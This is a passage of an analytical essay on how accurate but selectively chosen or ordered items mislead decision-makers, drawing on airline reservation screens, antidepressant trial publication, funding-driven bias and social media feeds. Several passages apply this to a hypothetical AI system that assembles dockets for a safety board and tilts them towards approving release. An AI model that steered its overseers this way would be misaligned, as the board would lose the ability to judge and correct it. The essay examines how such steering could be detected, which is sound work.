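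Klenk's appeal to function also gives a way to tell steering from simple bias. Suppose the lopsided dockets come from a filing system that lists favourable findings first because the testers who produce them work faster. If the board began to distrust findings about data leaks, the filing system would go on as before, but an AI system that selects for approvals would switch to whatever findings now won approval. Observing this difference takes a run of dockets. The odds of three in a million rule out luck, but not the filing system, which would produce the same twelve dockets. A change in the board's reactions would distinguish the filing system from steering, without anyone having to decide whether the AI system has a mind.

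Intention still matters for blame. It would be unfair to call the conscientious official a manipulator just because her honest judgement of quality produced a lean. Tarsney accepts that mental states may bear on whether a system is blameworthy, and that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances. But he argues that a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Similarly, a board that ends up at 94% on evenly split evidence needs to find the lean and correct for it, whether the lean is called manipulation or bias, and it can do neither without looking at the pool.

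### What the theories need in order to judge patterns

The table gives each account's verdict on the three cases, with Noggle's norm in its repaired form.

| Account | Finding | Docket | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Passes | Fails if the pool is out of reach | Fails if the pools are out of reach |
| Failure to track reasons | Passes | Fails if deliberate | Fails if deliberate, and the evidence is better |
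| Attention in proportion to relevance | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Mistake Account | Passes | Fails if the board takes it as representative | Same, plus misplaced trust in the source |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Depends on why it was chosen | Depends on why it was chosen | Same, and the evidence is better |
| Cluster concept | Little resemblance | Some resemblance | More resemblance |
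| Rational manipulation | Passes | Depends on the motive for each omission | Lack of space stops being an excuse |
| Semi-ideal conditions | Can fail if it comes first | Fails | Fails |

An act-by-act test covers only the column for the finding, and on most of the accounts nothing there is wrong. Almost all of the accounts can be used to condemn the docket and the year, but several need an addition first. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would have to specify that the lean itself must not be hidden, since knowing only that somebody made a selection hardly helps a board. Gorin and Renzo would have to accept that, at least for AI systems, a persistent failure to track the pool is enough without proof that it was deliberate. Klenk would have to include reasons against the outcome that the influence serves. Tarsney would have to replace public information with the pool and compare a docket with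 a fair one of the same length, and choosing the fair one is itself a practical problem. Benn and Lazar would have to add up effects across findings as well as across people.

Cohen's view needs no additions, though turning it into a rule would require drawing a line that he says does not exist. Breakey's view needs the most change. His conditions assess the speaker's reason for withholding each fact separately, and the agenda setter can honestly cite lack of space for each of the eighteen missing unfavourable findings. Breakey would have to ask the agenda setter to explain the eighteen omissions together.

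## Airline reservation screens: accurate listings in a biased order

In the early 1980s, several airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to look up flights, and they ranked their own flights above their rivals'. The flight details were accurate, so American regulators focused on the rule that ordered the listings.

A *computer reservation system* let travel agents see many airlines' fares, times and free seats and book tickets. American Airlines' system was Sabre, and United's was Apollo. The federal appeals court ruling *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (7th Cir. 1985) puts Sabre's share at 43% of US travel agencies by revenue and Apollo's at 27%. Few agencies had more than one system, and 57% of all airline ticket revenue passed through them.

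Here the pool was the flights in the database, the docket was the list a travel agent saw, and the agenda setter was the airline that owned the system. One ranking rule produced a new docket for every query, so a small bias in the rule could affect a large share of the country's ticket sales.

### How the ranking worked

An agent typed in two cities, a date and a preferred time. The system first chose which flights to consider. For journeys with a change of plane, it built connections only through airports on a list, so connections through other airports never appeared. It then scored the flights, for example by how far each departure was from the requested time, and displayed them in order of score. The screen had room for about eight flights, and the agent had to press a key to see more.

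The reservation system listed flights with the lowest scores first, and its owner could bias the scoring. In a hypothetical example from the Seventh Circuit, United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a non-stop flight at 12:00, and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. The table includes these two flights and two more invented non-stop flights that were not in the court's example.

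| Flight | Minutes from noon | Penalty | Score | Place without penalty | Place with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United, 12:25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| Frontier, 12:00 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| United, 11:15 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 4 | 3 |
| Third airline, 12:20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 2 | 4 |

The third airline's flight drops from second place to last, although it leaves closer to noon than either United flight. The agent's screen shows the correct departure times of all four flights but not the penalty. Checking each line against the airlines' timetables would reveal no errors.

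The court thought a moderately alert agent would not be fooled into believing that United's flight was more convenient. But many customers don't care about the exact time, and a system's owner could combine the penalty with other devices to push a better flight onto the next screen, where an agent might never look. *Airline Deregulation, Computerized Reservation Systems, And Travel Agents* (Nicholls, 1985) likewise says that busy agents tended to take what appeared first or early unless their customers pressed them.

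This bears on the most doubtful step in the argument about dockets, the assumption that the deciding body takes what it reads for a fair sample. Travel agents were professionals, and some must have known that Sabre favoured American. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the system. The order could still steer an agent who knew this, because she was short of time and the first acceptable flight was good enough. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) points out that travellers relied on the agent to tell them what was available and usually didn't see the screen. The influence was therefore hidden from them, even though it was fairly open to the agent.

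### How much business the order moved

Writers on the subject often repeat that agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum give this figure in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), citing a source from 1990, some years after the period of open bias. The figure doesn't measure the effect of order, because a neutral system would also put the most suitable flights on the first screen. The Department of Transportation likewise says that agents were most likely to book the flight on the first line, partly because it was likely to suit the customer best and partly just because of its position. To separate the two causes, someone would have to shuffle the order, as researchers later did with search results.

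Estimates of the money involved came mostly from parties to a dispute. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990) grew out of an antitrust suit that Continental Airlines brought against American and United. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, compared several estimates in *Airline Competition* (1986). A 1983 analysis for United had concluded that United's revenue would be 13% higher if an agency used Apollo instead of a competing airline's system. United later argued that only about half of this was a true gain, and that the rest was business it would have lost if the agency had used a rival's system. But that loss would also suggest that the choice of system affected bookings.

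Consultants working for eleven rival airlines estimated the profit from such extra sales at more than half a billion dollars for each of the two big systems between 1978 and 1990. United estimated its own at about $42 million for 1978 to 1984. Much of the gap came from different assumptions. The consultants treated 40% of the extra revenue as profit and assumed that half of the gain would continue under the new display rules of 1984, whereas United used 10% and assumed that none would. GAO found that the consultants had counted some revenue twice, and it considered the evidence too weak to make its own estimate.

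The display was only one cause of the extra sales. GAO also mentions a "halo effect", in which agents automatically prefer the airline whose system they use. The evidence supports the Seventh Circuit's cautious conclusion that bias brought in millions of dollars, but not a precise figure.

### The 1984 rules

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines until it closed at the end of 1984, issued rules that took effect in November of that year. The main rule barred each airline-owned system from using carrier identity to select or rank flights. The 30-minute penalty on competitors plainly breaches this rule. The Board also required systems to use a minimum number of intermediate airports when building connections, so that an owner could not hide rivals' connections by leaving out their airports.

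The Board let system owners choose their own ranking formula, within limits. The Department of Transportation's *Display of information* (2012) preserves the rules as last amended. They allowed an owner to rank flights by any features of the service that did not directly or indirectly reflect carrier identity, as long as the system applied them consistently to all airlines and markets. Departure time and journey time would both qualify.

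Under the same text, anyone could ask for the ranking criteria, the weight of each one, the specifications the programmers had used, and the intermediate airports the system used for a given pair of cities. A rival airline could then, in principle, score its own flights and check whether they appeared where they should.

The Board could regulate the screens without finding a traveller whom one had misled. The Seventh Circuit upheld the rules in 1985, and the Department of Transportation, which took over from the Board, cites the ruling as authority to ban practices that tend to deceive a significant number of consumers. The other half of the legal case was unfair methods of competition, which the statute also covers, and much of the pressure for rules came from airlines that were losing bookings. The rules are therefore good evidence that a regulator can police the order of listings, but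 weaker evidence that it regarded the order as manipulation of the reader.

### How owners responded

The Board's rules covered only each system's principal display, so some owners created biased secondary displays. The Department of Transportation got the owners to agree to stop and later banned the practice. The rules against price discrimination also required uniform booking fees, and United and American set theirs at levels that more than tripled the charge for some airlines.

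Criteria that looked neutral but suited the owner's schedule were harder to deal with. Apollo relied heavily on *displacement time*, the gap between the departure time a customer asked for and the time a flight left. Suppose a customer asks for 9:00. One option leaves at 9:05, requires a change of plane and takes six hours. Another leaves at 9:40, makes one stop without a change of plane and takes four. Ranking by displacement time puts the connection first, although it arrives 85 minutes later and carries a risk of missed flights and lost luggage. The criterion didn't mention any airline, but it favoured United and US Airways, Apollo's main American owners, because they routed many passengers through hubs. It hurt Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express, which did not.

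Alaska estimated that it could lose $15 million a year in revenue. The travel agents' trade association complained that its members had to search through five screens to find a one-stop flight that was faster than the connections listed above it. Apollo's defenders answered that agents could call up another display with a few keystrokes. The Department replied that agents were often too rushed to do so, and that owners biased their displays because they knew this.

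Another such criterion was the *on-line preference*, which ranked connections on one airline above connections between two. It had an honest rationale, since many travellers prefer to stay with one airline, but it could also rank later arrivals above earlier ones. Reno Air described a search for flights from Newark to Reno after 12:30 p.m. in which Apollo listed seventeen single-airline connections before one that combined an American flight with a Reno Air flight. The combination arrived earlier than all seventeen, and more than four hours earlier than nine of them. Each screen held about seven lines, so the combination could appear no earlier than the third screen.

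Friedman and Nissenbaum use the on-line preference to introduce their analysis of bias in computer systems. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups in favour of others. Because of the word "systematically", the definition applies to a run of outputs, so nobody could establish bias by inspecting one accurate flight listing. They make the same point about an imagined database that matches organ donors with patients. If the patients on the first screen are regularly favoured over those on later screens, the display is biased even if every medical record in it is correct.

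The Department had evidence that the systems' owners knew apparently neutral ranking criteria could favor some airlines over others. American had asked it to reduce other systems' use of *elapsed time*, the total length of a journey, as a ranking factor. American's internal documents showed that ranking by elapsed time tended to push American's own flights down the list.

In 1997 the Department added two rules. Each system had to offer at least one display without the on-line preference, and that display had to be as easy to use as any other. Every display also had to either make significant use of elapsed time in selecting flights or rank single-plane flights above connections. Sabre put the cost of creating the extra display at $120,000, which is small compared with the losses Alaska claimed.

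Studies after 1984 found that owners kept an advantage, but did not isolate how much of it came from the screen. GAO's *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* reports that owners still earned substantial extra revenue after the rules took effect. GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* describes another possible source of the advantage: some airlines ran their internal reservations on the same hardware and software as the system they supplied to agents, which could make their own flights easier and more reliable to book. The two largest vendors told GAO that the differences had little effect on bookings, though they were working to remove them.

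### Why the US rules ended

The Department of Transportation abolished most of its rules for reservation systems in January 2004 and let the ban on display bias lapse on 31 July that year. By then airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and travellers could compare flights on the internet. The Department of Justice had pointed to both changes and urged close scrutiny if airlines tried to buy stakes in the systems again.

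Those reasons are only partly convincing. A vendor without an airline has no flights of its own to favour, but it can still sell places at the top of the list. The problem also continued online. Consumer Reports (2013) recalls that its research, beginning in 2000, found "disturbing evidence of bias" in how travel websites presented fares.

The United States has since regulated display bias again, but with a weaker rule. The Department of Transportation's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* prohibits *undisclosed* display bias and sets minimum disclosures for biased displays. The European Union kept the older approach in its 2009 code of conduct, Regulation 80/2009, which requires vendors to present airlines' data neutrally and comprehensively in their principal displays and bars ranking criteria related to carrier identity. Disclosure alone would have done little to help the agents of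 the 1980s, who could know about a bias and still lack the time to work around it.

### Judging a ranking when relevance is disputed

The regulators could judge the ranking rule because they knew which flights were available to rank. Airlines supplied their schedules to the systems, so an investigator could list the flights between two cities and compare that list with the screen. Most of the features that mattered were numerical, such as time and number of stops. The ranking rule was a computer program, so its owner could disclose the criteria and weights.

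Even with these advantages, the Department struggled to define a good order. In 1996 it proposed that ranking criteria be "rationally related to consumer preferences". It expected to act only if a display was likely to mislead many consumers by listing clearly inferior flights first, and if the criteria seemed designed to help the owner. Sabre, American, United and Delta called the proposal too vague, as did Midwest Express, whose complaint had helped start the proceedings. The Department postponed the proposal and adopted the narrower rule on elapsed time.

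Publishing ranking criteria can also lead airlines to distort the data used for ranking. When reservation systems ranked non-stop flights by elapsed time, airlines submitted unrealistically short schedules to move up the list. The systems' operators agreed to stop using elapsed time to rank those flights.

A safety board's docket is harder to judge than a list of flights. Suppose the AI system preparing it ranks findings by the number of trials behind them. This criterion doesn't depend on which side a finding supports, and a statistician could defend it. It puts a finding of no data leaks in 2,000 conversations far above one that the new system ignored an order to stop in 3 of 50 trials. If cheap, favourable tests tend to have more trials, the docket will lean towards release, much as ranking flights by displacement time favoured airlines with hubs. An auditor could check that the system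 applied the criterion consistently. To object to the criterion itself, she would have to argue that a few failures to stop matter more than a large sample, and experts could reasonably disagree with her.

She might also have no complaint to start from. Alaska Airlines knew its own timetable, could look up its flights on Apollo and had $15 million a year at stake. No one is similarly placed to object when a finding is left off a safety board's docket, unless the people who ran the test learn what the board was shown.

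## Antidepressant trials: sound studies and a misleading record

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use to support its application. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and afterwards submit the results, including the raw data. Doctors mostly learn about trials from journals, where companies, authors and editors decide what appears. The FDA's files are therefore the pool, and the journal articles are the docket, although no single agenda setter draws it up.

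Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews of 74 short-term trials of twelve antidepressants with the journal articles on those trials. The trials tested the drugs against a placebo in 12,564 adult patients. To find the articles, the researchers searched databases and reference lists, then asked the manufacturers, eventually by certified letter. They counted a trial as unpublished if they found no article.

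| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A trial was questionable if the FDA thought it neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because the drug did no better than placebo on the main measure but did better on several others. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found 48 that looked positive, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials in its files to be positive, or 51%.

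The journals also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues calculated each drug's *effect size*, the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The overall effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%, and the increase for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. Every drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the journals misled doctors only about how well the drugs worked.

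### Missing trials and flattering articles

Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 were never published and 11 were published as successes. In those 11 trials, the drug had failed on the main measure the company had specified in advance, and the article presented a different, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failure, and two reported it less prominently.

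A test of a single article can catch this only if the tester has the trial's protocol, the plan the company filed beforehand. Few of the articles explicitly identified a main measure, so a reader without the protocol had little to check. Each article is itself a selection from everything the trial measured.

No test of a single article can catch the 22 missing trials, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of their effect. If a perfect check of every article against its protocol had led all 11 flattering articles to report their trials' failure, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would still have been positive. By this estimate, omission alone raised the share of positive trials from 51% to 73%, and the flattering articles raised it to 94%.

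The inflation in effect size can be divided in a similar way. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 for published trials, 0.15 for unpublished ones, and 0.31 for all trials. Omission therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 inflation, and the way articles reported their results accounts for the other 0.04. Reporting alone inflated the effect of fluoxetine (Prozac). All its trials were published in journals, but its published effect was 14% larger than its effect in the FDA's data.

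Readers could hardly have detected the omissions from the journals alone. One common check, the *funnel plot*, graphs each trial's result against its size or precision. If small, disappointing trials are missing, the plot tends to be lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applies this check to the published trials and finds no visible lopsidedness, although the unpublished share was 60% for sertraline and 67% for bupropion. The missing trials were about as large as the published ones (median 146 patients against 153), so a check for missing small trials was poorly suited to finding them.

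The comparison has limits. Turner and colleagues left out articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished were in print. They studied whether the drugs worked, not their side effects. They also couldn't tell whether trials were missing because companies hadn't submitted them or because journals had rejected them. Poor quality seems an unlikely reason, because well-funded companies had designed the trials to international guidelines. The record misled doctors whichever explanation is right, and a record can become lopsided even if nobody withholds a result.

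### Funding researchers who already agree

In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent heart attacks. A large randomised trial then found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) cites an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

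Researchers had disagreed about how to test these drugs. A cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective. Manufacturers funded the second group. The money helped them publish a great deal, write textbooks and sit on FDA advisory panels, and their method became standard even among scientists without industry funding. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

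Holman and Bruner call this *industrial selection*. It requires that researchers use different methods, that their profession rewards productivity with influence, and that industry can choose whom to fund. It can happen without anyone changing a view or misreporting a result for money.

They make the point with a model in which funding cannot corrupt scientists. Twenty scientists choose between no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. As in Weatherall and colleagues' model, they test the option they favour, share results and update by Bayes' rule. Unlike in that model, their methods differ, so the drug may succeed 40% of the time in one scientist's trials and 52% in another's. Occasionally a newcomer replaces a scientist and adopts the method of someone in the community, with productive scientists more likely to be copied. The company pays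 for extra trials by any scientist whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.

A simplified calculation shows how company funding can distort the combined results. Suppose that ten scientists each run 75 trials of the drug per round. Five use a method that gives a 52% success rate and five use one that gives 38%, so their combined results give the true figure of 45%. The company now pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five scientists whose method gives the higher success rate. They run 875 of the 1,250 trials, and the combined figure rises to 47.8%. A newcomer's chance of learning that method rises from 50% to 70%. Once eight of the ten scientists use it, the combined figure passes 50%, and the drug appears to be better than no treatment.

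In Holman and Bruner's simulations, even modest industry funding made the community of scientists much less likely to settle on the better option. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then had nobody to favour. Public grants for the most productive scientists made the problem worse, because the company's favourites were productive partly due to industry money. Public grants did help when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in deciding who was productive.

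Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows from the start how often each scientist's trials will succeed, which no real funder could know. In their own model, the company has to learn this from the results of the scientists it funds. To their surprise, the company could still pull the community towards the wrong conclusion, and more easily when the scientists' methods varied more. They also found that a second funder that chose scientists at random made this harder. They doubt that a public agency could reliably tell which work industry had paid for, as Holman and Bruner's more successful policy requires.

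Neither model measures how common industrial selection is in real research. In both, scientists share results but never investigate why their methods disagree, though real researchers sometimes do. Many researchers who had received industry funding helped lead the trial that exposed the heart drugs' harm.

### Passing on other people's results

Industrial selection changes which studies exist. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model does not interfere with research and only shares real results that happen to favour action A, the worse one. A calculation using one of their settings shows why this is so effective.

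Twenty scientists each try action B ten times per round, and B succeeds 55% of the time. The policy makers are unsure whether B's success rate is 55% or 45%. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies their odds in favour of B by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides the odds by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a difference of one in B's favour. But about 26% of these honest studies have more failures than successes, by an average of three.

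The propagandist can therefore expect about five misleading studies per round, which together contain about sixteen more failures than successes. A policy maker who also hears directly from ten scientists gets about ten more successes than failures from them. In a typical round, her odds in favour of B fall to less than a third of what they were. She would have to listen to sixteen of the twenty scientists to keep her odds from falling.

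Double-counting accounts for some of this. If she counted each study only once, nine scientists would be enough. When Weatherall and colleagues reran their simulations without double-counting, the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern was similar.

Larger studies leave the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 100 trials per study, about 13% of studies favour the wrong action, and with 1,000 trials fewer than one in a thousand do. Adding scientists often helps the propagandist if each policy maker still listens to the same number of them, because there are then more misleading studies to choose from.

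Weatherall and colleagues also model a propagandist who runs his own studies and publishes only the ones he likes, which is closer to the antidepressant case. He does best with very small studies. If he can afford 1,000 trials of B, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the failures, about 450. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and leave him with nothing to publish. But forwarding other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry work.

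Weatherall and colleagues suggest that real policy makers, unlike those in the model, might discount evidence if someone could have filtered it, or spot a propagandist by comparing his results with everyone else's. They add that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. They rely on historical evidence as well as the model to support their claim that selective sharing delayed action on tobacco.

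### Registering trials before the results are known

Medicine's main remedy has been to make the full pool of trials visible. A sponsor enters each trial in a public register before anyone knows the result, and states what it will measure. Readers can then see that a trial took place even if no article appears, and can check whether an article's main measure is the planned one. A test of an AI system's dockets would also need the full pool to be visible.

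The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that it would make advance registration a condition of publication, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of basic results.

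Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had 30 trials of these drugs, with 13,747 patients, and again considered half of them positive. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with the failure plainly reported, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials, while the 2008 paper reported 3 of 36.) Six were never published. The remaining two were published only in a joint article, which combined their data, departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out, and reported a positive result.

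Inflation of the effect size fell by half, from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones (0.29 in the journals, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data). The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. But the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in trials, so this restriction removes some of the results most likely to go unpublished.

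The improvement was uneven. Turner and colleagues found no bias for the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. For vilazodone, the FDA had two positive trials and five negative ones, but journals published only the positive ones. Both articles agreed with the FDA's verdicts, so a doctor who checked them against the FDA's reviews of those two trials would have found nothing wrong, and could still have believed that the drug had succeeded in every trial.

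There is some evidence that registration contributed to the improvement. None of the six missing trials in the update's list has a public registry number, whereas all 22 trials with a number reached a journal in some form. However, five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone, so a few decisions about one drug could explain most of this pattern. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part, and they cite a similar decline in bias for heart and diabetes drugs after the 2007 law. They also allow that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have caused much of the change without new rules.

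Compliance was still poor in January 2022, when Turner and colleagues were writing. More than $5 billion in fines had accumulated under the 2007 law, and the government had not collected them. Many journals that claimed to require advance registration still published trials that sponsors had registered late or not at all. Turner and colleagues cite a study of depression treatments, which found that proper registration and reporting had become more common but were still very rare years after both became mandatory.

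They favour a stricter format, *Registered Reports*, in which a journal reviews the question and methods and makes a preliminary decision to publish before the researchers begin. The result therefore can't influence that decision. By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered this option, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

Registration helps less against the propagandist, who can still circulate real results, though a policy maker who suspects him can look up the rest. It helps least against industrial selection, because a register lists only trials that someone has funded. Even if every sponsor had published everything, a complete register of trials on irregular heartbeats would have contained many short trials that counted heartbeats and few long ones that counted deaths.

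## Social media: true vaccine stories and reordered feeds

Researchers who suspect that a social media feed is lopsided usually have nothing to compare it with, because nobody records everything people could have read. Facebook partly filled this gap by releasing data on how many users had viewed each widely shared link. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used the data to study what Americans read about COVID-19 vaccines in the first three months of 2021, when the vaccines were new. In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, they estimated that unflagged stories raising doubts about the vaccines did 46 times as much to reduce people's willingness to get vaccinated as posts that fact-checkers had flagged. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the unflagged stories were factual, and many focused on statistical anomalies that made the vaccines look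 dangerous.

### Persuasion multiplied by exposure

A story can put large numbers of people off a vaccine only if it is persuasive and many people see it. Allen, Watts and Rand measured persuasiveness in two survey experiments, which VaccineNation, a vaccine news site, describes. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 posts that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and afterwards how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Seeing a single debunked post lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect varied a good deal between posts, and false posts were not necessarily persuasive.

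The second experiment used 90 widely shared articles about vaccines and 10,122 Americans. Separate raters scored each headline for how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which political party it favoured, and how harmful it made the vaccine seem. Only implied harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. Headlines from mainstream outlets and low-quality sites did not differ significantly in effect. False headlines lowered vaccination intentions more than true ones, but the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for implied harm, so knowing whether a headline was true added little to predicting its effect.

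The researchers then moved from these 130 headlines to Facebook as a whole. They identified 13,206 links about the vaccines that users had publicly shared more than 100 times, and used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict how persuasive each headline would be. They combined each prediction with the number of users who had viewed the link to estimate its total effect. The links received 2.7 billion views. Flagged posts received 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%, and links from sites rated low in credibility received 5.1%.

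The most viewed link was to a *Chicago Tribune* article headlined "A Healthy Doctor Died Two Weeks After Getting a COVID Vaccine", followed by the news that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating. It received 54.9 million views and, according to Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, reached more than a fifth of Facebook's American users. That is over six times the views of all the flagged posts combined, so the headline would have done as much damage as all of them if it were only about a sixth as persuasive as they were on average.

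Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that flagged and unflagged vaccine-sceptical content together lowered vaccination intentions by 2.3 percentage points per American Facebook user. If the unflagged stories had 46 times the effect of the flagged posts, the flagged posts account for about 0.05 of a point, and removing all of them would have left about 98% of the effect in place.

The researchers also estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content, a figure Allen calls back-of-the-envelope. Facebook had 233 million American users, and 2.3% of that is 5.4 million, so the estimate presumably allows for people who changed their stated intentions but not what they did. The estimate is based on survey answers that people gave right after seeing one headline, not on observed vaccinations. Users scrolling past the same headline at home may have paid it less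 attention.

The data covered only links and left out photographs, videos and text-only posts, so VaccineNation's account treats the total as a lower bound. Including the missing material could also change the 46-to-1 ratio if false claims are more common in videos than in links to news articles.

### Why fact-checking missed most of the effect

Fact-checkers flagged posts that were false, out of context or a mixture of true and false. The *Tribune* headline didn't clearly fit any of these categories, since the doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and the CDC was investigating. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) points out that the article acknowledged the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the link probably never opened it.

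Flagged posts had so few views partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people. The comparison therefore measures the harm that remained after fact-checking, and doesn't show that fact-checking was nearly useless. Without it, the flagged posts, which were more persuasive per view, might have reached a much larger audience.

The unflagged stories misled people in two ways, each of which needs a different kind of test. Some headlines were misleading in themselves. The *Tribune*'s suggested that the vaccine had killed the doctor, but the article didn't state this as fact. Allen gives another example from outside the study, the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 American election, which reported that officials had found military ballots in the rubbish, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The story was real, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of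 them for Trump. An act-by-act test could catch headlines like these if it assessed the impression they leave as well as their accuracy. Rand recommends that headline writers ask whether a headline is "likely to cause inaccurate perceptions".

Other stories mislead only through selection and volume. ScienceAlert quotes Allen and her colleagues as saying that unflagged stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on Facebook. Suppose that 50 million healthy people receive a vaccine, and that one healthy person in 100,000 would die in any two-week period without it. Then 500 of them will die within two weeks of vaccination by coincidence. A newspaper that accurately reports one of these deaths, under a headline saying that doctors have found no link to the vaccine, has done nothing wrong, and a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. But a user whose feed contains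 ten such reports, and nothing about the millions of people who came to no harm, may well conclude that the vaccine is dangerous.

The study can't show how much of the total effect came from selection. Its experiments showed each participant a single headline, and the total is the sum of the predicted effects of headlines seen separately. The study is therefore strong evidence that checking for truth misses most of the harm, but much weaker evidence that only a pattern test could find it. A test of single headlines for implied harm might have flagged many of the same stories. But it would also have flagged accurate warnings about real side effects, and it couldn't have determined how many reports of rare deaths were too many.

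The result could have come about without anyone intending it. An editor at the *Tribune* wrote one headline, users shared the article because it interested or worried them, and Facebook's software ranked it highly enough for tens of millions of people to see it. No person or office decided what an average user would read about vaccines that winter, and the fact-checkers had no false statement to flag.

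This makes it hard to decide what to do differently. Allen suggests that platforms prioritise reviewing content from the people and organisations with the most followers, and use crowdsourced notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. Both would direct attention to widely seen posts, which fact-checking for accuracy alone doesn't do, but reviewers would still judge each post on its own. Allen, Watts and Rand also accept that there is no simple way to weigh the harm of accurate but misleading stories against free expression. Facebook would be unlikely to shut out a mainstream newspaper for reporting a real death.

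### Moving hostile posts down the feed

The Facebook study estimated the effect of what people saw without changing anyone's feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered participants' feeds on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged X's "For You" feed before it appeared on the screen, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation.

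A large language model scored each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

The 1,256 people who completed the study used X for ten days. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the remaining seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added hostile posts to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100.

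Participants whose feeds had fewer hostile posts near the top ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while those who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

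Only the first treatment changed order alone. The extension deleted nothing, so a participant who scrolled far enough would still have found the hostile posts, but participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Order had the same effect on the safety board that stopped reading once it felt sure. The second treatment added posts from other participants' feeds, so it changed selection as well as order.

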